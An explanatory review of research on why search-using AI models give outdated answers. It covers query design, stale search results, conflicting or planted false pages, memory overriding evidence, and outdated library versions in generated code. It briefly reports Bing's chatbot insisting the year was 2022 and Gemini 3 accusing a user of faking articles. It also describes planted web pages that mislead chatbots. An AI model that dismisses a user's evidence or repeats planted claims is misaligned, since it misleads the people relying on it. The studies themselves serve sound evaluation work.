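In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It searched PayPal's website once, with Chriss's name in the query, and got 18 results. Without opening any of them, it replied that the statement was accurate and cited an outdated article on the site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) uses this case to introduce a larger study of models that search and still give outdated answers.

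A model that rightly decides to search can still give an outdated answer. It can write a poor query, the search engine can return old pages, and the model can then choose the wrong page or stick to what it remembers. If each of these four steps goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the user gets the current answer only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

### Queries that contain the old answer

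A query that includes Alex Chriss's name, rather than just "PayPal chief executive", tends to return pages about him, many of which date from his time in charge. Here the old name came from the user's question, but a model can also take an old name from memory or add a past year to the query.

A false detail in a question can lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model notices it. When Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in questions about real news, Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out the error 78% of the time but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 pointed out fewer errors (59%) but got 70% right, because its searches often found the true facts. GPT-5 got 19% right, barely better than guessing among the six options.

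In longer searches, models often base their queries on their own guesses instead of on pages they have found. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared when agents worked on BrowseComp, a collection of difficult questions that usually take many searches. For every model, more than half of the queries came from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a page that supported the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

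The researchers then removed every page that supported the right answer from the search index. The agents could still search, but they found only pages that were irrelevant or that looked relevant but lacked the answer. MiniMax M2.5 had answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts with no tools, but it answered 8.0% with the depleted index. The average for six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

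So the models could often produce the right answer from memory, but fruitless searching led them away from it. Caution may explain part of the drop, since an agent that finds no support for a guess has some reason not to give it as an answer. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and lose direction when they find no confirmation. This fits how the agents searched better than how they answered, because they based their queries on their guesses but often dropped a correct guess before answering.

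An outdated answer is easy to confirm because the web keeps the pages that support it. An agent that remembers Alex Chriss as chief executive and searches for him will find plenty of genuine articles that call him that. The experiment, by contrast, removed the pages that supported correct guesses. Starting from a guess can still be sensible, because a specific query often finds more than a vague one, but the agent also has to look for evidence that the guess is wrong.

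Fan and colleagues also wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 28–43%, which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new ones are probably no harder to research. The models seem to have lost points because they could no longer guess well from memory. Like LiveNewsBench's questions, though, these mostly concern facts the models never learned, so they don't test how readily a model replaces an outdated answer.

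### Old pages in the results

Even a good query can return old pages or miss the page with the current answer. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as an athlete's club or a company's latest quarterly revenue. For 223 of them, they saved the top ten results from Brave's search engine so that every model would see the same list. In 62 of the lists, they had to add the page they had used to establish the current answer because the search had not returned it.

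When a page is missing, the short extracts under the other results may still contain the answer. The next table shows how often at least one extract, excluding the inserted page's, contained the current answer or the old one.

| Kind of fact | Current answer in an extract | Old answer in an extract |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91% | 53% |
| Company finances | 90% | 44% |
| Athletes' clubs | 72% | 70% |
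| Senior company officers | 69% | 62% |
| New clauses in drug labels | 8% | 0% |

For athletes and company officers, the old answer appeared in the extracts almost as often as the new one, so a model that reads nothing else may have to choose between two names. For drug labels, the extracts seldom contained the new clause, and a model would have to open the label and read a long section to find it.

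The language of the question also affects accuracy. The six systems in Suzgun and colleagues' daily-news test averaged 79% on questions in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, some models found English pages that gave 10–12%, while the BBC Hindi article on which the question was based gave 7%. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages higher in the search results.

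Some publishers also keep AI companies away from their newest reporting. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and three of the six systems cited it in at most 0.2% of their answers, although every question came from a BBC article. Those three usually found the same facts elsewhere, but a local story may not have been reported anywhere else.

### Answering without opening a page

Luna opened no page in 54% of its runs with OpenAI's own search tool, yet 93.5% of its answers to plain questions were correct, so failures like the one about PayPal are uncommon. Such failures are much more common when a model reads only extracts. Across the seven model setups that used the saved results, 6.4% of the answers based on extracts alone were stale, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. On sports questions, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%, though the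 second figure reflects only one stale answer out of 48.

The comparison may overstate the value of opening pages, because some of the weaker models also opened the fewest. Walters and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test with 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. In one version the model had to find the evidence in the search results, and in the other the researchers put the athlete's current Wikipedia page directly into its input.

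| Model | Accepted the old club with no evidence | Accepted it after searching | Accepted it with the page in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures after searching, and giving it the right page corrected all 14. Qwen3-8B accepted only one outdated claim without evidence but 16 after searching, so most of its errors seem to have come from the search results rather than its memory. It also accepted eight outdated claims when the right page was in its input.

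The saved pages came in sections of up to 40,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Opening a full section costs about 8 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is easier to justify for a question about a drug label than for one about a midfielder.

Readers who opened the cited pages would usually have a chance to notice these errors. When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers.

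### Misled with the right page in hand

Many models do find and open the right page, and some of them still give the wrong answer. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, built a set of tests called TREK to find the stage at which this happens. They took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing collections, including FreshQA. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. The researchers then examined what the two models had got wrong:

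1. Software checks whether the search returned the pages that contain the answer, or other pages with the same information. If it didn't, a language model judges the queries. If they were poor, the failure lies in the query, and otherwise in the search results.
2. The model answers the question again with only the right pages. If it is still wrong, it has misread or misunderstood the evidence.
3. If it is now right, it answers once more with the original search results added. If that makes it wrong again, the other pages have distracted it.

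The reruns take place even if the original search missed the evidence, so one wrong answer can count as a failure both before and after retrieval. For GPT-5.4, 27.8% of the failures involved the query or the search results, and 88.9% involved what the model did afterwards. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.1% and 100%. These percentages, together with the published significance tests, fit only the following counts:

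| Where the failure arose | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Query or search results only | 2 | 0 |
| Both before and after retrieval | 3 | 6 |
| After retrieval only | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 26 |

In 13 of GPT-5.4's 18 failures and 20 of Gemini's 26, the search had found the information the model needed. Most of the failures after retrieval were distractions, in which the model answered correctly when given only the right pages but incorrectly when given the others too. Misreadings became more common on harder questions.

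With so few cases, the exact shares are uncertain. Chance also affects them, because each rerun happens only once. A model that gets a question right half the time, whatever pages it has, will succeed on the first rerun and fail on the second a quarter of the time, and that result counts as a distraction. Two human reviewers agreed closely with the software's labels, but they could see the labels as they checked them, which tends to raise agreement.

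The 18 failures are also far fewer than the 43 GPT-5.4 answers marked wrong. Before looking for causes, the researchers set aside cases in which the reference answer or the grading was wrong, and 76% of the faulty reference answers had gone out of date. GPT-5.4's true accuracy is therefore probably above 70.1%.

### Whether to blame the search or the model

In their daily-news test, Suzgun and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They attributed 38.8% of the 1,497 errors to a failure to find relevant material and another 32.7% to a source that covered the same topic but gave different details, like the English pages about Indian sailors. Misreading the right source accounted for 3.3%, and confusion about dates or outdated information for only 1.8%.

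Much of the difference comes from the questions. Suzgun and colleagues asked about details in articles published that day. Such details may appear on only a few pages and have few older versions, so the main difficulty is finding them. TREK's questions concern facts that have changed repeatedly, such as records and rankings, and every earlier answer may still be online. Nearly half of TREK's questions come from SealQA, whose makers revised each question until leading models kept failing on it. Questions chosen that way are likely to have confusing search results.

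The models also differed. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, got 69% of the daily-news questions right and made about 650 errors, 43% of the total. TREK's breakdown covers only its two best models, both set to reason at length. A stronger model that searches more thoroughly is less likely to miss the right page and more likely to also find several pages that contradict it.

The two teams also count errors differently. Suzgun and colleagues gave each error a single cause, chosen by a vote of three language models, which all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. When a model used a page with different details, they counted it as a retrieval error, although the model may have had a better page in its results and passed over it. Passing over a better page would count as a distraction in TREK. In the financial test described earlier, too, the models usually found relevant pages but picked out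 a slightly different number.

TREK's scores still depended heavily on the search tool. GPT-5.4 got 48.6% right without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search. Its score fell below the no-search level with the other tools, to 43.1% with Anthropic's search, 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, much as fruitless searches hurt Fan and colleagues' agents. The open model Qwen3.8-27B improved with every tool, from 16.7% without search to between 31.9% and 47.2%. Conflicting pages are the main remaining problem only for a strong model with a search tool it can use well. With a weaker tool, better search results would probably help more than better handling of conflicting pages.

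### Why the newest page can be wrong

Trusting the newest page is a less reliable way to avoid outdated information on the open web than in earlier collections of conflicting pages. Hu and colleagues found that the rule works on those collections because nearly all the misleading pages in them are older than the correct one.

One of their examples is the record for Grammy wins for Album of the Year. A page from before February 2024 names two sound engineers, tied on four wins each, and is out of date. A page from 2026 says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which may be accurate but answers a narrower question. A website could also republish the old article with a 2026 date, or make up a new record holder. Comparing dates with the correct page would rule out only the first of these pages.

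The date on a page can also differ from the date of the facts on it. An article published this morning may mention last year's winner, and a company's undated leadership page may be more current than a recent article. For a question about the past, such as who ran PayPal in 2025, the newest page may well give the wrong name.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of page by switching search off and giving models fixed sets of pages. Each set contained the right evidence and up to 20 misleading pages.

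| Pages in the model's input | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Right evidence only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With republished and invented pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by about six points. Republished and invented pages lowered scores much more, even when their addresses were plainly suspicious. In separate trials with GPT-5.4-mini, neither the number of outdated pages nor the position of the correct page made a clear difference, so the kind of page matters more than the amount of text.

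Some of this fall may come from the instruction to look for the latest value that fitted the question, which would make the models especially likely to accept an old claim with a new date. The task was also artificially hard in the last two rows, where about half of the misleading pages were planted. Even so, two people who checked 30 of the questions could identify the right answer every time.

The models relied heavily on pages' dates and web addresses. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and planted pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Judging a page by its source is reasonable as long as the source is what it seems, but PayPal's own site, a reliable source, still carried an outdated article.

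Planted pages did less harm when GPT-5.4-mini was asked to judge every page first, then answer only from those it considered relevant, current and trustworthy. Its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6% with addresses shown and from 34.0% to 43.1% with them hidden. With only outdated and off-target pages, however, the same procedure lowered its accuracy from 55.6% to 52.8%. It seems that the model can recognise many bad pages when asked, but sometimes rejects good ones too.

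### False pages on the real web

Hu and colleagues invented their false pages, but search tools also find false pages that are already online. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. More than one gave misinformation, both before and after the charity wrote about the claims.

Full Fact chose subjects on which false claims were already spreading, so its results don't show how often chatbots give misinformation in ordinary use. Chatbots made some of the errors before Full Fact had written about the claim. Better ranking can't solve this problem, because there may be no correction for a search engine to find in the first hours after a false story appears. An assistant can then say that it has found no reliable confirmation, or it can repeat the story.

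By August 2025, the chatbots in NewsGuard's tests no longer held back in this way, and they repeated false claims more often than a year earlier. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* attributes the rise to web search. Propagandists plant stories on little-read websites, social media and sites full of AI-written articles, and the chatbots treat these as credible. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because NewsGuard's tests didn't separate answers given with search from those given without it.

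A later test was more encouraging. The American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were better than ordinary search engines at not repeating them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Chatbots may have improved in the year between the two tests. Well-known propaganda is also easier to handle than a fake image from the same morning, because fact-checkers have often already written about it.

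### When the model keeps its old answer

A model can also have the current answer in its input and still give the one it learned in training. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) found that models readily accepted a text that contradicted their memory if it was coherent and convincing. But when they were also shown text that agreed with their memory, they tended to keep their original answer. When a fact has changed, search results often include both new pages and old ones that match the model's memory. A model that would accept a single article about Enrique Lores might reject it if the results also included three about Alex Chriss.

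Walters and colleagues looked for this contest inside three open models. They converted the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, which shows roughly which answer is ahead at that point. The input listed some facts about an athlete, including his old club, and then gave his current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B answered wrongly, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. When Gemma 4 31B answered wrongly, the old club was the first to rank higher and stayed higher.

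So even in the failures, the page raised the new club's score, but it did too little to lower the old club's. However, the researchers had put the old club in the input, so the models may have been relying on the user's list as much as on what they had memorized. The rankings also describe only what happened in each layer. To show the cause, someone would have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changed.

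One simple remedy is to repeat the question. In an ordinary search, thousands of tokens of web pages follow the question. Walters and colleagues retested models on lists of facts in which the models had failed to find the outdated line, this time repeating the full question after every page a model opened. This corrected 41 of 157 failures (26%).

Rejecting good evidence was fairly rare in the daily-news test. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 123 errors, or 8.2%, to models overriding their search results with their own reasoning or earlier beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share, at 21.2% of its errors, but that is only about 28 of its 2,100 answers. Some overrides were neither outdated nor unreasonable. For example, a BBC article gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, so the test marked the standard figure of 4,096 km as wrong.

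The best-known cases concern the date. In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, where to see the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, although it had opened in December 2022, and then insisted that the year was still 2022. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a similar argument with Gemini 3, which denied that it was 2025. When he showed it news articles as proof, it accused him of faking them. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the date and accepted it.

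## Stale assumptions in long conversations and coding tasks

Even an assistant that searches whenever a user asks a new question can give stale answers. In a long conversation, a fact it looked up correctly may change before the user comes back to it. In a programming task, the assistant may write code that assumes an outdated fact the user never asked about.

### When an earlier result goes out of date

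Suppose that at 10:00 a user asks for a company's share price, and the assistant looks it up and replies $41.20. At 11:00 the user asks what 50 shares would cost. The earlier price is still in the model's input, and unless the software adds a time to each message, nothing in the text shows that an hour has passed. The model can multiply the old price by 50 and answer $2,060, or it can look up the price again.

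The formula for the football coach also works here, with *t* counted from the lookup instead of the training cutoff. If the share price changes once a minute on average while the exchange is open, it will almost certainly have changed after an hour. If the user had asked about a published regulation that changes once a year on average, the chance of a change in that hour would be about 1 in 8,760, or 0.01%, so a second lookup would almost certainly be needless.

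In the earlier example, where a search costs 2 cents and a correction is worth 50 cents, searching was worthwhile above a 4% chance of error. The chance of error passes that level after 2.4 seconds for the share price and after about 15 days for the regulation. This assumes that any change matters, but it may not to someone who only wants a rough idea of the cost. If the exchange had already closed when the price was first looked up, the price would be the same an hour later.

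The age of a looked-up fact is much easier to establish than that of something in the model's weights, because the software that ran the tool can record the exact time of the lookup. A developer could give a share-price tool an expiry time of a few seconds and have the software fetch the price again once it expires. This is harder with general web search, because the same tool returns both share prices and regulations, which go out of date at very different rates.

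### Testing whether models look again

Most assistants leave the choice to the model. In *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) introduced TicToc, a test of how well models make it. (This team is unconnected with the earlier papers by authors named Cheng.) Their 2026 paper, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, expands the test to 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, such as auctions, hotel bookings and tax rules.

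In each conversation, the assistant has already used a tool, and the user then sends a message that the earlier result might answer. For example, a golfer who was told that every tee time was taken may ask for one again, and someone may have cancelled since. Each conversation comes in three versions, with a different time gap before the last message. The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast-changing settings, and three minutes, three days and three months in slow-changing ones.

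At least five people judged whether the assistant should answer directly or call the tool again in each version, and those who were unsure said which way they leaned. The researchers averaged the votes on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). They used the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which people had a clear enough preference.

The main score gives equal weight to the two possible preferences:

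score = ½ × (*r*/*R* + *d*/*D*)

Here *R* is the number of cases in which people preferred a new call, and *r* is the number of those in which the model made one. *D* is the number of cases in which people preferred a direct answer, and *d* is the number of those in which the model gave one. A model that always calls the tool scores ½ × (1 + 0), or 50%, and so does a model that never calls it. Without this balancing, a model could score 63% by always making the more popular choice, because one group has 1,904 cases and the other 1,112.

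It is unclear which group is larger, because Cheng and colleagues seem to have swapped the ends of their scale when describing the groups. The mistake is probably only in that description, since they use the scale correctly when explaining how they trained models. If the scoring had used swapped labels, a score of 65% would really mean 35%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. This score is little evidence of the models' ability, because the three versions of a conversation look identical without timestamps and a person would also have to guess. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none of the 18 scored above 65%. A model would score 65% if, for example, it made 80% of the calls people wanted and 50% of the calls they didn't want.

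Timestamps led most models to call the tool more often in both groups, including the cases where people considered the earlier result good enough. The models also called the tool more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may be using the number of messages to estimate roughly how old the earlier result is. If so, they could repeat a lookup needlessly after ten quick messages in three minutes, or reuse Friday's result when a user returns to a short conversation after a weekend.

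Most models did no better when the software gave the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", and the rest gained at most four points, so subtracting one timestamp from another doesn't seem to be the difficulty. Letting Qwen3 models reason first hardly helped either, because they seldom used the time information they had. Fewer than 4% of their written reasoning passages contained a timestamp, and fewer than 16% contained any word about time.

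A general reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples substantially raised the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but most other models barely changed. One example explained that if a sensor found the soil wet five minutes ago, the soil can't have dried out yet, but after four days the sensor should be checked again.

Further training worked better. The researchers used preference training on five open models with at most 8 billion weights, where the two responses being compared were a direct answer and a new tool call. The training required a wider gap between the two responses when people had agreed more strongly. For an average vote of *S*, the required margin was |*S* − 1.5|, which is 1.5 when everyone is sure and 0 when the vote is tied. The models trained on 50 settings and were tested on the other 26, and the researchers report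 large gains for all five. Since the test settings were new, the models must have learned something general about how quickly things change.

The models in TicToc are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better, but they still need timestamps. According to the *temporal awareness* page in the documentation for Open WebUI, a chat application, users can insert the current date and time into a prompt, and the model can call a tool that returns the exact time. To work out how old an earlier result is, the model also needs the time that result arrived.

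### Assumptions that nobody asks about

When a user asks for a program that draws a chart, the model has to write the names of a charting library's functions, their settings and perhaps the version of the library to install. The user hasn't asked about these details, and the model usually writes them from memory. If the library's developers have since renamed a function, the program will use the old name. Models made a similar mistake when they recommended David Hockney for a commission. The recommendation depended on his being alive, but the request didn't mention that.

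Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, explain why models seldom search when they write code that calls libraries. A model can write hundreds of library calls in one pass, and it looks up documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. It detects no gap when it has seen a function thousands of times in old code.

The break-even rule also gives a misleading result if a model applies it to one call at a time. Suppose a program contains 100 library calls, each with a 1% chance of being out of date. No single call reaches the 4% threshold, so the model would check none of them. Yet the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. It makes more sense to check the whole program at once, for instance by running it.

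Studies suggest that models often call outdated functions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found models using deprecated functions at rates of 25–38% across eight Python libraries. Deprecated functions are ones that a library's developers advise against using and often plan to remove. The paper also cites a test in which the best models wrote correct code for a specified library version only about half the time.

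*LibEvoBench* tested models up to GPT-5.5, without tools, on about 124,000 items from 29 versions of three Python libraries. Depending on the item, the models had to fill in a missing call in code from a real project, name a function from its description, or recall its settings. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones. The drop was largest for the newest versions, and it was not explained by how close those versions were to a model's training cutoff.

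Most of the wrong answers were real functions from the same library rather than invented ones. These mistakes are harder to catch because a program that calls an existing function may run without an error.

In coding tasks, the newest information is sometimes wrong for the project. Large projects often stay on an old version of a library for years because upgrading can break other parts of the program. A model that searches the web for the library's latest documentation may write a call that the installed version doesn't have.

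### Old library versions

Many programs come with a list of the libraries they need, which can include the exact version of each. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the versions that ten models chose for 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow. The researchers told each model to write a version number beside every library it used.

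The typical version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff. For GPT-5.4 the lag was about 16 months. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff of the ten models (January 2026) and the longest lag, with a median release date of June 2023. The models also tended to pick the same few versions. For `requests`, a library that fetches web pages, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. An old release appears in years of code and documentation.

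Many of these old versions no longer install. Python 3.12, released in October 2023, dropped a component that older libraries need to install. On another set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed an automatic check under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under 3.12.

That other set has 724 tasks, each with tests that run the finished program. The next table shows how many programs passed all their tests under three conditions. In the middle column, the models wrote a separate list of libraries. When these five models did this on the Stack Overflow tasks, they named a version for only 6–19% of the libraries. In the last column, the researchers supplied recent versions with few or no known security flaws.

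| Model | Version beside every library | Versions mostly left out | Versions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 47.9% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 51.4% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1% | 32.3% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3% | 48.8% | 45.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6.5% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

Requiring version numbers made most of the programs fail for every model except GPT-5.4. Between 424 and 611 of the 724 programs stopped before any test could run, usually because a library failed to install. When the models left out the version numbers, they did about as well as when the researchers supplied them. Without a specified version, the test setup installed the latest release, as an ordinary installer would, in effect looking up the version number that the model had misremembered.

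If a developer leaves the version out, two people who install the program months apart may get different versions of a library. The developer can avoid this by letting the installer select the versions first and then recording them.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that the version numbers caused many of the installation failures. They left the code unchanged and replaced a failing version with one up to three releases earlier or later. Depending on the model, this fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of the cases they tried.

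### Whether current documentation helps

Giving a model the right documentation improves its code, but some programs still fail. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes that library developers had made after 11 models' cutoffs, and asked the models to write a short program using each changed function. With only a brief description of the change, 75% of the programs used the new function at least partly, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures were 93% and 66%. Overall, roughly 32% of programs both used the new function and ran when the models had only the description, compared with 62% when they had the documentation.

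Changed functions were harder for the models than new or replaced ones. When a function keeps its name but its settings change, a model can easily repeat the old pattern it memorized. Even with the documentation, only 58% of programs using changed functions ran. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the overall share of programs that ran from 66% to about 74%.

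These were mostly small models with 2023 cutoffs, so current ones probably follow documentation better. In *LibEvoBench*, which tested newer models, a description of the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues take this as evidence that models can use documentation, but some of the gain must come from the description making it clearer which function the original programmer had wanted.

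In *LibEvoBench*, stating the library version in the code brought no measurable improvement. The version was already fixed, and the model had to remember which functions it contained. Supplying versions helped most models a great deal in the table above because those versions determined what the computer installed. Reading the installed version is therefore useful mainly because it lets an agent fetch the documentation for that version. An agent can also have Python print a function's settings directly from the installed library, which is quick and can't be out of date for that computer.

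Documentation helps only if it covers the functions the program needs. When Wang and colleagues gave models 20 function descriptions per library in addition to the library versions, the share of programs that passed their tests changed by between −4 and +2 percentage points. Their software chose the descriptions by matching words in the task, which may not resemble the names of the needed functions. Most of the tasks may also have involved no changed function, which would have left little for the documentation to correct.

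A coding assistant that can search the web may still choose the wrong function call. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a task in which the assistant Zencoder had to compute a mathematical function with PyTorch, or with another library if the PyTorch version was too old to include it. Zencoder failed even with internet search. This is only one case, but it shows that the search has to cover the installed version as well as the function.

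Fetching documentation by default supplies it even when the model would not have looked it up. If each library needs 6,000 tokens of documentation, about as much text as one web search returns, three libraries would cost 14 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra. That is cheap for a program that someone might otherwise spend ten minutes repairing, but too much for a tool that completes one line of code at a time.

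### Errors that are easy to see and errors that aren't

Running the code is the simplest check, and coding agents can do it themselves. It works best for assumptions that make the program fail.

| Outdated assumption | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A function that the library no longer has | The program stops with an error | Running that part of the program |
| A library version that no longer installs | Installation fails | Installing it |
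| A function whose default settings have changed | The program runs but may give a different result | A test with a known right answer |
| A library version with a known security flaw | The program runs normally | A database of security flaws |
| A pattern that a safer function has replaced | The program runs normally | Current documentation |
| An AI model that a newer one has replaced | The program runs until the provider retires the model | The provider's list of models |

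An agent should run the program with the library versions the user has, because code that works in a fresh environment with the latest libraries can fail on a computer with older ones. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces a test of this problem. Each task has an older and a newer set of libraries, and a program has to run correctly under the versions it was written for.

Security flaws are the most serious of the errors that running a program won't reveal. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model chose version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, a library for encrypting data. That version installs without a warning but has seven known security flaws. When the ten models had to name versions, they chose at least one with a known security flaw in 37–56% of the Stack Overflow tasks, depending on the model.

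That range overstates the harm from old version numbers. Wherever a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the latest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases had known flaws too. When GPT-5.4 wrote a separate list and named hardly any versions, 28% of its tasks were still affected, compared with 46% when it named nearly all of them. The 18-point difference is a better estimate of how much harm its outdated choices added.

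Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws made little difference. GPT-5.4's figure fell from 46% to 44%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 51% to 55%. Most of the flaws were public before the models' cutoffs, but avoiding them requires recalling which flaw affects which version number. Supplying safer versions from a database lowered the figures to 11% and 15%. Software can run this database check on every list of libraries, whether or not the model flags a problem.

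Outdated advice can also make a program worse without making it fail. *RustEvo^2* (2025) gives an example in Rust, a programming language whose compiler checks that a program uses memory safely. A model wrote an older pattern that turned off some of those checks, even though a newer function made that unnecessary. The program worked, so running it would not have revealed the problem. When told about the newer function, the same model used it correctly.

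The names of AI models go out of date in the same way. If a developer asks for a program that uses Anthropic's best model, an assistant with a June 2026 cutoff can't name Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September. It will probably name an older model, and the program will work because providers often keep old models available for a year or more. The developer may then pay for an outdated model for months before noticing. An agent can prevent this by checking the provider's current list every time it writes a program that calls an AI model.
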